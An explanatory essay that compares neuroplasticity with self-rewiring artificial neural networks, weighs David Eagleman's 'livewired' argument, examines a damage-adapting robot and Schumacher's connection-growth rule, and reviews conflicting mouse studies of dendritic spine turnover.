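# Livewired brains and self-reconfiguring artificial networks: the evidence and the analogy

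## Synapses, artificial connections and the ways each can change

Neuroplasticity is the capacity of a nervous system to change with experience. Even adult brains keep forming new connections between nerve cells and losing old ones. The neuroscientist David Eagleman uses the word "livewired" for systems of this kind, which keep physically reconfiguring themselves as they learn and have no final state. He argues that engineers could build machines the same way. With most artificial neural networks now in use, engineers finish training the network before putting it to use. Judging his argument requires some basic vocabulary from both fields and some care with the word "rewiring", which people use for at least five different kinds of change.

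### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its branches, called dendrites, collect input from other neurons. If that input pushes the cell's electric charge past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called an action potential down its axon, a long extension that in some neurons measures more than a metre (Kelly, *Neurons and Glia*, 2022). The axon ends at a synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another. The pulse releases chemicals there, which act on receptors in the next cell and change its charge. Excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely.

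The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?*, and far more synapses. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that contained about 500 million synapses.

Excitatory synapses typically sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions with a neck and a head. Researchers can watch spines under a microscope in a living animal, so much of the evidence about rewiring consists of spine counts. The size of a spine's head also roughly indicates the strength of its synapse. In their review *Rewiring of adult neural networks*, Fauth, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that a larger head goes with a stronger synapse, and that synapses on larger spines last longer.

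An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which does a small sum:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are the outputs of other units, the w's are numbers called weights, and f is a simple function (a common choice turns every negative total into zero). A weight corresponds loosely to a synapse's strength, but it can change from positive to negative during training, whereas a neuron in the brain generally either excites or inhibits the cells it contacts. This is known as Dale's principle, and *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) lists it among the things artificial networks usually ignore.

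Training sets the weights. A program measures how far the network's output is from what its designers want, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions, training ends and people use the network with its weights fixed. Etter thinks a brain is unlikely to separate learning from use so cleanly, but adds that animals do not learn and act in one continuous stream either, since they alternate between waking and sleep. The split persists in machines partly for practical reasons. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents built on language models (programs in which such a model carries out tasks step by step) run with frozen weights because continual updating is costly and complex.

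### Five things that "rewiring" can mean

The quickest change is in activity, meaning which neurons fire at a given moment. It happens within milliseconds and need not alter any connection. A neuron in the visual cortex can fire in response to a vertical bar and fall silent at a horizontal one without any change in its synapses. Likewise, a language model can answer two prompts differently with the same weights. This can look very much like learning. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. When the model started afresh on each task, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Adding records of its earlier attempts to its input text raised success to 49.4% without changing its weights. Updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. A system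 can therefore improve with experience without changing its connections or their strengths.

Neuroscientists have studied changes in connection strength, or weight changes, the most. The standard example in the brain is long-term potentiation, in which a rapid train of stimuli to a neural pathway strengthens its synapses for hours or longer, largely because the receiving side gains receptors. In an artificial network, every ordinary training step changes weights.

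Rewiring in the strict sense, or structural plasticity, changes which connections exist. Fauth and colleagues report that stimulation of the sort that strengthens synapses can also produce new ones within minutes, though the full process takes hours or days. Ordinary training of an artificial network has no equivalent, because the designers fix which connections exist, but some special methods do. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the training program periodically deletes a share of the weakest connections and adds the same number elsewhere.

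People also say "rewiring" when a whole region of the brain seems to change its function. Caltech's example is a blind person in whom signals from touch arrive in the area that usually receives visual input. Neuroscientists dispute how far such a region takes on a new function. Even where it does, the change is little evidence that synapses have formed or disappeared, since stronger signals along existing connections could produce the same result. There is no good equivalent in artificial networks. An engineer can retrain an image classifier on another kind of data, but the engineer is then giving the whole network a new task. No single part of it loses its usual input and takes on a neighbouring function while the rest carries on as before.

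The remaining candidate is the learning rule itself, the procedure that determines how experience changes weights or wiring. The best-known brain example comes from the Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (BCM) theory. In it, moderate activity in the receiving neuron weakens an active synapse and high activity strengthens it. The threshold between the two slides, rising after a period of high activity, so the same stimulus could strengthen a synapse one day and weaken it the next. Neuroscientists call this metaplasticity. Theorists have relied heavily on the idea, but evidence that it matters in working circuits has been limited and has come largely from depriving animals of a sense, as *Systemic pharmacological suppression of neural activity reverses learning impairment* (2024) acknowledges. A sliding threshold may also not count as a change of rule, since the threshold is a quantity in the BCM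 equation and the equation itself stays the same.

The machine example is clearer. Reinforcement learning systems learn from rewards, and researchers normally write the formula for updating their weights by hand. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues instead used a program to search for the formula in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), formulas found this way also work in environments that were not used in the search. The formula in this example is new, although people designed the search procedure.

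### Hebbian and homeostatic change

Two terms describe the direction in which activity pushes a connection. They apply to strength and to wiring alike.

Hebbian change, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the neurons at its two ends are active together. Take a neuron A with an excitatory synapse onto a neuron B. A fires, and B fires just after. The synapse grows stronger, so the next time A fires, B is more likely to follow. In its simplest mathematical form the rule is

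change in w = η × x × y

where x is A's firing rate, y is B's, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The trouble with it shows up at once. Let A fire at a steady rate of 1, let B's rate equal w times A's, and set η at 0.1. Each step then adds a tenth to the weight, and after 25 steps it is almost eleven times what it was. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek that results when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

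Homeostatic change works the other way, moving a neuron back towards a target level of activity. If an experimenter alters the chemistry around neurons in a dish that normally fire about five times a second, their firing rate drifts, then returns to normal over the next 24 hours. The neurons restore it by multiplying the strengths of all their incoming synapses by a common factor. Suppose Hebbian strengthening of the synapse from A has raised B's rate from 5 pulses a second to 6.4. If B's rate is proportional to its input, multiplying that synapse's strength by 0.78 returns B to about 5. If B had a second input half as strong as A's, it would shrink by the same factor and still be half as strong. Feighan, Thakare and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Convergence and divergence of molecular mechanisms in Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity* that scaling steadies the neuron and preserves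 the relative strengths in which Hebbian change has stored information.

It is tempting to conclude that the two processes simply balance. Zenke and Gerstner argue that they can't, at least not by themselves, because homeostatic change is too slow. Their illustration is Oja's rule, which adds a braking term to the Hebbian one:

change in w = η × (x × y − w × y²)

With A's rate at 1 and B's equal to w, the bracket becomes w − w³, which is positive when w is between 0 and 1 and negative above 1, so the weight settles at 1. But the brake works only if it responds quickly. When Zenke and Gerstner made it depend on a running average of B's rate, with an averaging time twice the timescale of learning, the firing rate swung up and down. In a simulated network with more realistic neurons, the correction had to act within seconds to minutes to keep activity from growing out of control, whereas the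 scaling that experimenters observe takes hours to days.

They acknowledge that their figure may be wrong by a factor of five or ten, and that much of the gap would close if the true value were at the slow end of that range. They still think most known homeostatic processes are too slow, and infer that brains also have faster ways to stabilise themselves, perhaps by weakening a neuron's other synapses whenever it fires very fast.

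Synapses are also formed and removed in the same two directions. In Hebbian rewiring, a neuron that helps make another fire gains more synapses onto it. In homeostatic rewiring, neurons deprived of activity grow spines and overactive ones lose them. Blocking activity for more than eight hours can be enough to trigger this growth. But Fauth and colleagues also cite a substantial number of experiments in which long silencing led to fewer spines, and suggest that the homeostatic response may hold only within certain bounds.

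### A weight of zero and a missing connection

An input with weight zero adds nothing to the unit's sum, and neither does an input with no connection, so two networks that differ only in this respect give the same output for every input. Fauth and colleagues observe that some modellers have therefore thought that the mathematics of weight change already covers rewiring. They point out that equivalence at one moment does not imply equivalence over time.

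A small calculation shows why. Suppose the second weight of a unit is zero, its input is 2, and the error signal reaching the unit is 0.5. The gradient for that weight is the input times the error signal, which is 1, and the weight's own value is not part of the product. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next training step moves the weight from 0 to −0.1, and the connection then affects the output. If the connection is missing, there is no weight to change. Software often represents a missing connection by multiplying the weight by a mask of zero. The mask sets both the signal and the gradient to zero, so ordinary training cannot change the weight, as *Magnitude Attention-based Dynamic Pruning* (2023) explains. The connection remains inactive until a separate procedure activates it.

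That procedure has to choose which absent connections to add. Existing weights differ in size, which gives a reason to delete one and keep another. But *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that absent weights are all zero, so picking out the promising ones takes extra information, which uses memory and computation. Evci and colleagues use the gradient each absent connection would have if it existed. They start the chosen connections at zero, so adding them doesn't change the output until the next training step.

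Brains have something close to a connection of weight zero. *Learning with filopodia and spines* (2024) reports that filopodia, thin protrusions without a distinct head, make up as many as 30% of the protrusions on adult dendrites. Their synapses lack the receptors for ordinary fast transmission, so they are silent unless something else has already excited the receiving neuron. But they are easy to switch on. A stimulation protocol that did not strengthen mature spines did strengthen filopodia, and some of them began to look like spines within minutes. Where there is no synapse, an axon and a dendrite must first pass close enough to touch, and the contact then has to form and survive.

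Synapses also take up space and energy, so a brain could not keep a silent one in reserve for every pair of neurons. With 86 billion neurons there are more than 10²¹ such pairs, and nearly all are unconnected. Conventional artificial networks are mostly dense, meaning that each unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. All the connections that this fixed plan allows are already present, and training can bring any of them into use or silence it by changing a number.

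## Eagleman's argument from the brain to self-reconfiguring machines

Eagleman makes his case for machines that rewire themselves in his book *Livewired* (2020), on his website and in interviews he gave around the time the book came out. He doesn't set it out in steps, but taken together his statements amount to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Connections in the brain change throughout life.
2. The brain learns by means of this change.
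3. Whole regions of the brain can switch to new work.
4. Present machines lack this ability.
5. The brain is an existence proof: a self-reconfiguring system already exists, so such systems are possible.

Conclusion: engineers can build liveware (his noun for a livewired system), and engineering should go in that direction.

In The Guardian's *The evolution of the brain, mystery of consciousness*, Eagleman makes the very strong claim that the brain's neurons, each with 10,000 connections, are "constantly reconfiguring every second of your life". With that many synapses, some are surely forming at any given second. But each takes hours or days to form fully, so most of the change from one second to the next must be in activity or in the strength of existing synapses.

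Eagleman uses surfing to illustrate the link with learning. In *David Eagleman*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that beginners have to think about every movement, while experts can no longer explain what they do because practice has burned the skill into their circuitry. According to Stanford University's *Can you rethink how you think?*, he has also pointed out that brain imaging can distinguish a violinist's motor cortex from a pianist's. This difference fits the premise, but it does not show whether practice made new synapses or strengthened old ones.

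Eagleman's evidence that brain regions can change function includes children who function after losing half the brain and blindfolded adults whose visual areas begin responding to touch and sound. In Digital Trends' *Neuroscience's superstar explains how A.I. is weak, why we dream, and more*, he adds that nobody could tear half the circuitry out of a phone and expect it to work. He complains that AI researchers copied neurons and the changing strengths of their connections but left out everything that changes inside the cell, from the channels in its membrane to the activity of its genes, because those things are hard to measure. He compares this to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

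Part of this fourth premise was already too broad in 2020, because Evci and colleagues had by then described their method for deleting and adding connections during training. That part is more accurate as a claim about the networks that most people use.

Eagleman concedes on his web page for *Livewired* that "we have no idea how to build this stuff", but he thinks building liveware should be possible because every reader has three pounds of it in their skull. He expects the next century to be "all about liveware".

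### Why "livewired" and not "plastic"

Eagleman traces the term "plasticity" to the psychologist William James but uses it sparingly, because plastic takes a shape and then keeps it, whereas the brain never reaches an end point.

The objection is only partly fair, because brains also have to retain some things. Eagleman says that the visual cortex "cements itself into place" within a few years, and that he would recognise Fridman if they met again after 35 years. "No final state" therefore has to describe the brain as a whole, since some parts may hardly change for decades.

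To explain how a brain can do both, he borrows an idea that the writer Stewart Brand applied to cities. A city has layers that change at different speeds, from fashion, the fastest, through government and buildings to nature, the slowest. In the brain, Eagleman suggests, some chemical reactions inside neurons respond to events at once, while other features are almost fixed. Over time, memories move from the fast layers to the slow ones. This would explain Ribot's law, the rule in neurology that older memories are more stable than newer ones, which is why a person with dementia may remember childhood but forget last month.

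Eagleman doesn't give a mechanism for this attractive idea. In the interview he lists several things that change, including receptors, the structure of the neuron and the molecules on DNA that turn genes up or down. He doesn't say how fast each one changes or what would carry a memory from one layer to the next.

Eagleman suggests that brain areas settle sooner when the data they receive are more stable. The visual cortex hardens early because people see much the same angles, colours and shapes throughout life. The areas that sense and move the body stay malleable for longer because people grow, gain weight, break their legs and ride bicycles, all of which change the data those areas receive.

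Fridman asked whether malleability then depends on genes or on the data that come in. Eagleman answered that "the malleability itself is a genetic thing", which leaves his hypothesis open to two readings. Each area might track its input and become less malleable the more stable that input is. Or evolution might have given each area a timetable for hardening that suits the input it usually gets. Thomas Schumacher's *Livewired Neural Networks* (2021), which borrows Eagleman's word for a type of artificial network, raises the same two possibilities. If brain areas track their input, an engineer building a machine on the same plan would have to give it some way to measure how fast its data are changing, whereas if evolution set the timetable, the engineer could write one in.

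### The need for relevance

A system that keeps changing also needs something to determine which experiences should change it, which Eagleman calls relevance. People meet far more data than they can use and store what matters to them. Survival is the most basic concern, and others, such as careers and friends, build on it. Eagleman says a paralysed woman learns to steer a robotic arm because she is hungry and there is food in front of her. He suspects that older people change less partly because they have less reason to, and that an 80-year-old who lost a job and had to learn to program a website would manage it.

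He thinks computers have nothing like this, so a robot that rolls into a room has no reason to go to one place over another. At the time of the interview, he was writing a piece arguing that anyone who wants to build a robot should start with the stomach.

Relevance is a sixth premise, because changing connections do not supply it. The premise also needs narrowing, because an artificial network in training already has an objective, such as reducing an error, and that objective determines which features of the data alter its weights. But the network has no stake in its own survival. Eagleman wonders whether a machine could do without that stake, so long as it cared about some things more than others.

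### The wolf and the Mars rover

Eagleman brings these ideas together in a comparison that gives the book's penultimate chapter its title. A wolf with its leg in a trap gnaws the leg off and works out how to walk on three. Eagleman says it can do this because the parts of its brain that sense and move the body adjust to the new body plan, and because it wants to reach food and its pack. The Mars rover Curiosity got a front wheel stuck in the soil and "died" because its makers had programmed it for four wheels and it now had three.

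Eagleman has the wrong rover. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, was still working when he gave the interview. Spirit was the rover that got permanently stuck, and one of its six wheels had failed in 2006. By then it had driven for three years on the other five, dragging or pushing the dead one, according to *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009) from NASA JPL, which ran the mission. The dead wheel was also useful, because in 2007 it scraped a trench that exposed nearly pure silica, which may have formed in a hot spring. NASA's *Rover's Wheel Churns Up Bright Martian Soil* shows the trench.

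In 2009 the rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand, and that November a second wheel failed. NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter* announced in January 2010 that the rover would continue as a fixed science station. The head of the Mars programme said, "Spirit is not dead". NASA last heard from the rover in March 2010.

So Spirit operated for years with a different body plan, as Eagleman wished a rover could, but people worked out how to drive it that way. Earlier in the mission, when the same wheel began to resist turning, human planners decided to drive the rover backward on the other five, as NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Rovers Roll Into Martian Winter* describes. After Spirit sank, engineers rehearsed escapes with a test rover in a sandbox in California. Engineers on Earth still take over when a rover gets stuck, according to Mobility Engineering's *Robotic Space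 Rovers Keep Getting Stuck* (2026). The corrected example still supports Eagleman's claim that the rover could not adapt by itself, but not the claim that losing a wheel ended its mission.

The trap is also a poor analogy for the sand. A trap holds one leg, so a wolf can escape by losing it. All five of Spirit's working wheels were slipping and had sunk about halfway into the ground, so losing one would not have helped.

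### A robot that learned to limp

Years before the book came out, a walking robot had done much of what Eagleman asked for. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot with 18 motors and a camera for estimating its own speed. For each gait, 36 numbers specified how the joints swung.

Most of the work took place before any damage. A program simulated millions of gaits on an intact robot and sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg and so 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. For each combination the program kept the fastest gait it found, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

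The researchers then damaged the real robot. When its speed drops, the robot picks a promising gait from the map, tries it and measures its speed. It then corrects the predictions for that gait and similar ones, so a single failure can lower the predicted speeds of many gaits. In choosing the next gait to try, it balances high predicted speed against uncertainty about gaits it has little information on. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait in the map. After the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits still predicted to be fast included many that hardly used that leg.

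The table compares the gaits that the robot found with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait the robot found, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

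In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed about eight trials and just over a minute to recover. A robotic arm with eight joints did about as well under 14 kinds of damage, usually recovering in less than 30 seconds.

No connections formed or disappeared in this robot. It updated its predictions and selected a different set of 36 numbers. It also had no drive to survive, since the researchers had programmed it to walk as fast as possible. Recovering from a lost leg therefore requires neither livewiring nor a drive to survive, and the wolf's success is weaker evidence for either than Eagleman supposes.

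However, the robot can choose only among gaits that the simulations found in advance, so an injury that ruined all of them would leave it without a working gait. When Cully and colleagues took away the map and let the robot search the 36 numbers directly, it found no gait that worked. *Robots with instincts* (Adami, 2015, in *Nature*) described such robots as mining a memory of their past achievements, although this robot's achievements had all taken place in a simulator.

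Cully and colleagues think that injured animals draw on an existing sense of what their bodies can do, though they don't think animals use their algorithm. If so, the wolf's first steps on three legs may come partly from movements it could already make. Rewiring might matter more over the following weeks, as the wolf gets better at those movements.

### What an existence proof shows

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something exists but may not show how to find it. For example, any group of 367 people includes two who share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 dates, but the proof does not identify the pair.

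The brain shows that three pounds of matter can keep rewiring itself for decades and still work, so such a system is possible in principle. Eagleman concludes that people could build one, which also assumes that engineers can reproduce whatever makes the brain livewired. To support this assumption, he told Digital Trends that the brain is "a machine in the end", in which other cells drive every cell, and that almost all neuroscientists suspect it can be replicated. This seems a reasonable bet. But brain cells also grow, feed and repair themselves, and nobody knows how much of this biology livewiring requires.

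The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara found a related problem in the book. In his review for *Times Higher Education*, *Livewired* (2021), he admires the long chapter on feeding new kinds of sensory information to the brain. But he objects that Eagleman contradicts himself by calling the brain "very different from a digital computer" and then writing, a few pages later, that it "acts as a general purpose computer".

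Both statements could be true if one is about how the brain is built and the other is about the range of things it can do. But the choice between them matters to the argument. If a brain is a general-purpose computer in the strict sense, an ordinary chip could run a program that adds and removes simulated connections, without any change to the hardware. If physical change is essential, that program isn't liveware and engineers need new materials. Eagleman's definitions differ on whether the change must be physical. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defined liveware as a system that constantly reconfigures itself "physically". The definition on his website omits that word and requires only machinery that reconfigures itself to suit its surroundings, which a program on a fixed chip could arguably do.

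Eagleman is also optimistic that engineers can find a method. When Fridman pointed out that trillions of organisms had died in the evolution of the brain, Eagleman replied that "all we have to do now is peek at the blueprints". He admits that this is hard and that tens of thousands of neuroscientists are still trying, but he expects a few general principles to emerge, as they did for DNA after Crick and Watson worked out its structure.

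O'Mara gives a reason to doubt that the brain offers a blueprint for engineers to follow. Eagleman stresses how the brain shapes itself by interacting with the world, but O'Mara thinks Eagleman underrates two other influences: chance events during development, which make even identical twins differ, and the brain's own constant internal activity. If O'Mara is right, a wiring diagram of one adult brain would record just one outcome of a process of growth, and engineers would have to reproduce the process itself.

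### Schumacher's growth rule

Schumacher proposes one such process for artificial networks, extending Hebb's idea to neurons that are not yet connected. He reasons that if two neurons are often strongly active at the same time, they probably represent things that go together in the world, so the network should connect them.

While the network processes an input, the program keeps a short list of the units that are unusually active for their layer. After the network produces its output, the program takes each pair of listed units that lie in different layers and calculates the gradient that a connection between them would have. It adds the connections with the largest gradients and deletes a proportional number of existing ones, starting with those whose weights are closest to zero. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights.

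The list is meant to save computation. A network of a million units has about 500 billion possible pairs, too many to check at every step, whereas a list of 1,000 units has 499,500. The list also steers the search towards useful connections, because strongly active senders tend to produce large gradients. Schumacher adds this list to the gradient method of Evci and colleagues, and it would let a network grow connections between distant layers.

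Schumacher also gives each connection its own learning rate, which starts high and falls as the connection ages. He borrows the idea from insurance, where actuaries give more credence to an estimate based on more data. By the same reasoning, a weight should change quickly when it is new and barely change once it reflects many examples. This resembles Eagleman's layers, with a connection's age determining how fast it changes. Schumacher hopes this will let a network learn from a few examples without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new.

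Schumacher proposes a design and argues that it should work, but he reports no experiments and leaves basic settings open, including how many connections to add at each step. He also accepts that some coincidences are noise, so a network might connect unrelated things, much as people see patterns that aren't there.

Slow learning in old connections may not protect old abilities as well as Eagleman hopes. The deletion rule is based only on the size of a weight, so it could remove an old, small weight that some rarely used skill needs. And when an old unit gains a new input, its output can change even if its old weights stay the same. Only experiments could show how much damage these two effects do.

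### Cost and desirability

Even with a working method, it would be unclear whether liveware is worth having. One drawback in humans is that they are born with what Eagleman calls a "half baked brain" and spend years absorbing language and customs before they can look after themselves. Alligators come with most of what they need, and by his account they have hardly changed in 100,000 years. He considers the human approach the winning one because it let people take over the planet. But the alligator's brain shows that largely fixed machinery can do its job, just as the human brain shows that liveware can.

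Eagleman's principle that a circuit should harden when its data stop changing also counts against liveware as a general recommendation. Engineers who freeze a network that reads printed digits are doing what his account of the visual cortex would suggest. Liveware would be useful where the data keep changing, as they do for a robot that may lose a leg far from anyone who could repair it.

Eagleman himself described a further drawback on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Because livewired brains adapt to the people around them, he said, crowds can talk themselves into terrible things, with each person taking the others' approval as a sign that they are right. Schumacher expects something similar of artificial networks. They would come to reflect the information they received and the behaviour that was rewarded, so people would have to choose both carefully and keep monitoring what the networks did.

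## How often synapses form and disappear in the adult brain

Eagleman's first premise, that connections in the brain change throughout life, is well supported in mice. Researchers have watched individual spines appear and vanish in young adult, middle-aged and very old animals. They have agreed much less on the rate. In two studies published in the same issue of *Nature* in December 2002, the share of cortical spines that disappeared within a month was about half in one and about 4% in the other.

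### Finding the same spine again

A spine is only about a thousandth of a millimetre across, so finding the same one a week later requires preparing the animal. Researchers start with mice that carry a gene for a fluorescent protein that only a few of their neurons make, because the dendrites would blur together if every neuron glowed. In *Long-term in vivo imaging of experience-dependent synaptic plasticity in adult cortex* (2002), Trachtenberg, Chen and colleagues used mice in which about 1% of the pyramidal neurons (large excitatory cells) in layer 5 of the cortex glowed green.

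Studies also differ in how they see past the skull. Trachtenberg and colleagues cut out a square of bone 5 millimetres wide, left the membrane beneath it in place, sealed a glass cover over the hole and gave the mice 7 to 10 days to recover. Other groups grind the bone until it is thin enough to see through.

A two-photon microscope scans an infrared laser across the tissue under the window. A molecule of the protein lights up only if it absorbs two photons at almost the same instant, which in practice happens only where the beam is focused. Any light the protein emits must therefore come from that point, so a computer can build a sharp picture point by point, at one depth after another.

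The next day the researchers lightly anaesthetise the mouse again, fix its head under the microscope and look for the same stretch of dendrite, which they recognise by its shape. Trachtenberg and colleagues did this daily for eight days and less often after that. They worked within a tenth of a millimetre of the brain's surface and recorded whether each spine was present or absent. They ignored spines that pointed towards or away from the lens, because the microscope blurs depth more than width.

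### Checking that a spine carries a synapse

A spine, which appears as a glowing bump on a dendrite, does not necessarily have a synapse. To check, researchers have to examine the tissue with an electron microscope after the animal is dead. In *Altered Synaptic Dynamics during Normal Brain Aging*, Mostany, Anstey and colleagues (2013) preserved the brain after the last imaging session, sliced it and used the imprints of blood vessels to find the dendrite they had been watching. They burned small marks beside it with a laser to help them find it again after embedding the slice in resin. They then used an ion beam to shave about 18 nanometres at a time off the block, and imaged each new surface with the microscope. They traced the dendrite through a thousand of these images to see whether each spine formed a synapse with an axon.

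Trachtenberg and colleagues used an older version of this method, cutting thin sections, to reconstruct 18 spines, four of which were less than a day old. Two of the four had clear synapses, one touched an axon that had no machinery for releasing transmitter, and one had no clear contact with an axon. Four spines are too few to give a reliable percentage, but Mostany and colleagues cite earlier work in which spines that lasted less than four days were less likely to carry synapses than persistent ones. Daily spine counts therefore probably exaggerate how many working synapses a neuron gains and loses in a day.

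The counts could also mislead because some excitatory synapses sit directly on the shaft of the dendrite. A spine might grow out underneath one of these, lift it up and later set it down again, without the neuron gaining or losing a synapse. If this were what usually happened, retracted spines would leave synapses on the shaft. Trachtenberg and colleagues had seen at least 28 spines retract from the two stretches of dendrite they reconstructed, but they found only 17 excitatory synapses on the shafts, and only seven of the lost spines had stood within half a micrometre of one. Most of the lost spines therefore did not leave a synapse behind.

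The branches that carry the spines hardly changed. Trachtenberg and colleagues followed 125 dendritic branches for 8 to 32 days and saw none appear or disappear. An adult cortical neuron can evidently swap synapses quickly, but in ordinary conditions it connects only with axons that already pass within a spine's reach.

### What a turnover figure leaves out

The usual summary of such data is the turnover ratio. Trachtenberg and colleagues calculate it as

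turnover ratio = (spines gained + spines lost) / (2 × total spines)

If a dendrite with 100 spines loses 10 by the next day and gains 10 others, the ratio is 20/200, or 10%. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (2026) instead describes dividing by the number of spines without doubling it, which would give 20% for the same observations. Mostany and colleagues divide by the length of the dendrite.

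Whatever the formula, the ratio measures how many spines changed but not which ones. Two imaginary dendrites show why this matters. Each has 100 spines and replaces every spine it loses. On dendrite A, every spine has a mean lifetime of 10 days. On dendrite B, 50 spines are permanent and the other 50 last 2 days on average. If the impermanent spines are equally likely to vanish at any age, the number of original spines left after t days is 100e^(−t/10) on A and 50 + 50e^(−t/2) on B.

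| Days later | Originals left on A | Originals left on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 74 | 61 |
| 7 | 50 | 52 |
| 14 | 25 | 50 |
| 30 | 5 | 50 |

Dendrite B loses about 20 spines on the first day and dendrite A only about 10. But half of B's original spines are permanent, while A has almost none of its original spines left after a month. High daily turnover therefore need not mean that the network is being rewired. After one week the two dendrites look nearly the same in the table, so an experimenter who compared only the first and seventh days could not tell them apart.

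The cortical neurons that Trachtenberg and colleagues watched were much more like B. About 20% of their spines disappeared from one day to the next. On any given day, 17% of the spines were transient ones seen in only one session, 23% belonged to a group with a mean lifetime of two or three days, and 60% lasted for all eight days. When the researchers looked for 157 of the lasting spines about 30 days after the first session, 132 were still there. That is 84% of the lasting group, or about half of all the spines. The researchers estimated that the lasting group had a mean lifetime of around 120 days, though some of these spines might last for the animal's whole life.

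### The disagreement over the cortex

In the other *Nature* paper, Wen-Biao Gan and two colleagues studied the same type of neuron but thinned the skull instead of opening it. In 2005 Yi Zuo, Gan and others followed spines for much longer. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus* (2015), Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer studied spines in the hippocampus, which lies deeper in the brain. The four studies, all in mice, differed widely in their findings on how long spines last.

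| Study | Region | Age | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trachtenberg and colleagues | Barrel cortex (touch from the whiskers) | 6–10 weeks | Daily for 8 days, then up to a month | About 50% of spines left after 30 days |
| Gan and colleagues, 2002 | Visual cortex | Adult | One month | About 96% left |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2005 | Several cortical regions | Adult | Up to 19 months | 20–26% turnover |
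| Attardo and colleagues | Hippocampus, area CA1 | Adult | Every 3 days for 3 weeks | Mean lifetime of about 10 days, after correction |

The results of the 2002 papers may differ partly because the two groups studied different areas of the brain. Ole Ottersen and Johannes Helm, who wrote the commentary accompanying the papers, suggested this, according to Fagan's news report *Dendritic Spine Stability*. Later evidence supports the suggestion to some extent. *Transient and persistent dendritic spines in the neocortex in vivo* (2005) reports that in six-month-old mice, spines turn over more slowly in the visual cortex than in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and includes the barrel cortex.

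The same paper suggests that age also matters. The share of spines that lasted at least eight days was 54% in mice 35 to 80 days old, 66% at 80 to 120 days, and 73% at 175 to 225 days. Trachtenberg and colleagues had found the same turnover in mice that entered the experiment at 34 and 74 days old, and took this as evidence that they were measuring adult turnover. The later figures suggest that spines in those mice were still becoming more stable. Gan and colleagues' younger mice also lost more spines than their adults, keeping only 73% over a month. The BioNumbers database entry on that study, *Stability of dendritic spines in visual cortex*, lists this lower figure, so a reader could easily mistake it for the adult result.

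Neither explanation is enough, because the gap persists when researchers study the same brain region. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2007), in *Choice of cranial window type for in vivo imaging*, compared the two kinds of window in the barrel cortex of mice about four months old. They saw high turnover and strong activation of glia, the brain's support and immune cells, during the first month after surgery through an open-skull window, but not through a thinned skull. They proposed that disturbance from the surgery helps explain why earlier open-skull studies had reported turnover above 20% within one to four days, while thinned-skull studies had found only 1–2% in three days.

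The 2007 paper also came from Gan's group, so its comparison supported the group's own low figures. Trachtenberg and colleagues had tested their windows for damage. Spine density under the glass matched that in preserved tissue, the neurons' resting electrical fluctuations were about the same in mice with and without windows (4.6 and 5.0 millivolts), and electron microscopy showed no sign that glia had multiplied. These checks were sensible, but none of them measured turnover. Spine density would stay the same if surgery sped up gains and losses equally.

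Recent work supports Xu and colleagues on the glia. *Mesoscale Recovery of Microglial and Neuronal Dynamics After Craniotomy Across Wide Cortex* (2026) reports that microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, reacted strongly to open-skull surgery, and that the reaction grew during the first week. They barely reacted when the skull was thinned or made transparent, but with these gentler methods, regrowing bone began to cloud the view after about a week.

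Inflammation may not fully explain the difference between the two methods, because it isn't clear that their results agree once it subsides. Mostany and colleagues used open-skull windows but waited at least three weeks before imaging their adult mice. In mice aged three to five months, dendrites had 0.26 spines per micrometre. Over four days they gained 0.05 and lost 0.06 per micrometre, each roughly a fifth of the total. *Learning-Dependent Dendritic Spine Plasticity Is Reduced in the Aged Mouse Cortex* (2020) used thinned skulls in mice of the same age and found that 2.7% of spines formed and 2.9% disappeared over two days. The difference between the results is too large to be explained by the longer interval in the first study.

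So either the effects of surgery last longer than a month or the methods differ in some other way. Researchers may detect more of the smallest spines with one method than with the other, and these spines are the hardest to see and the quickest to disappear. Trachtenberg and colleagues say that the smallest spines were close to their detection limit, but Xu and colleagues report that their two kinds of window gave images of comparable quality.

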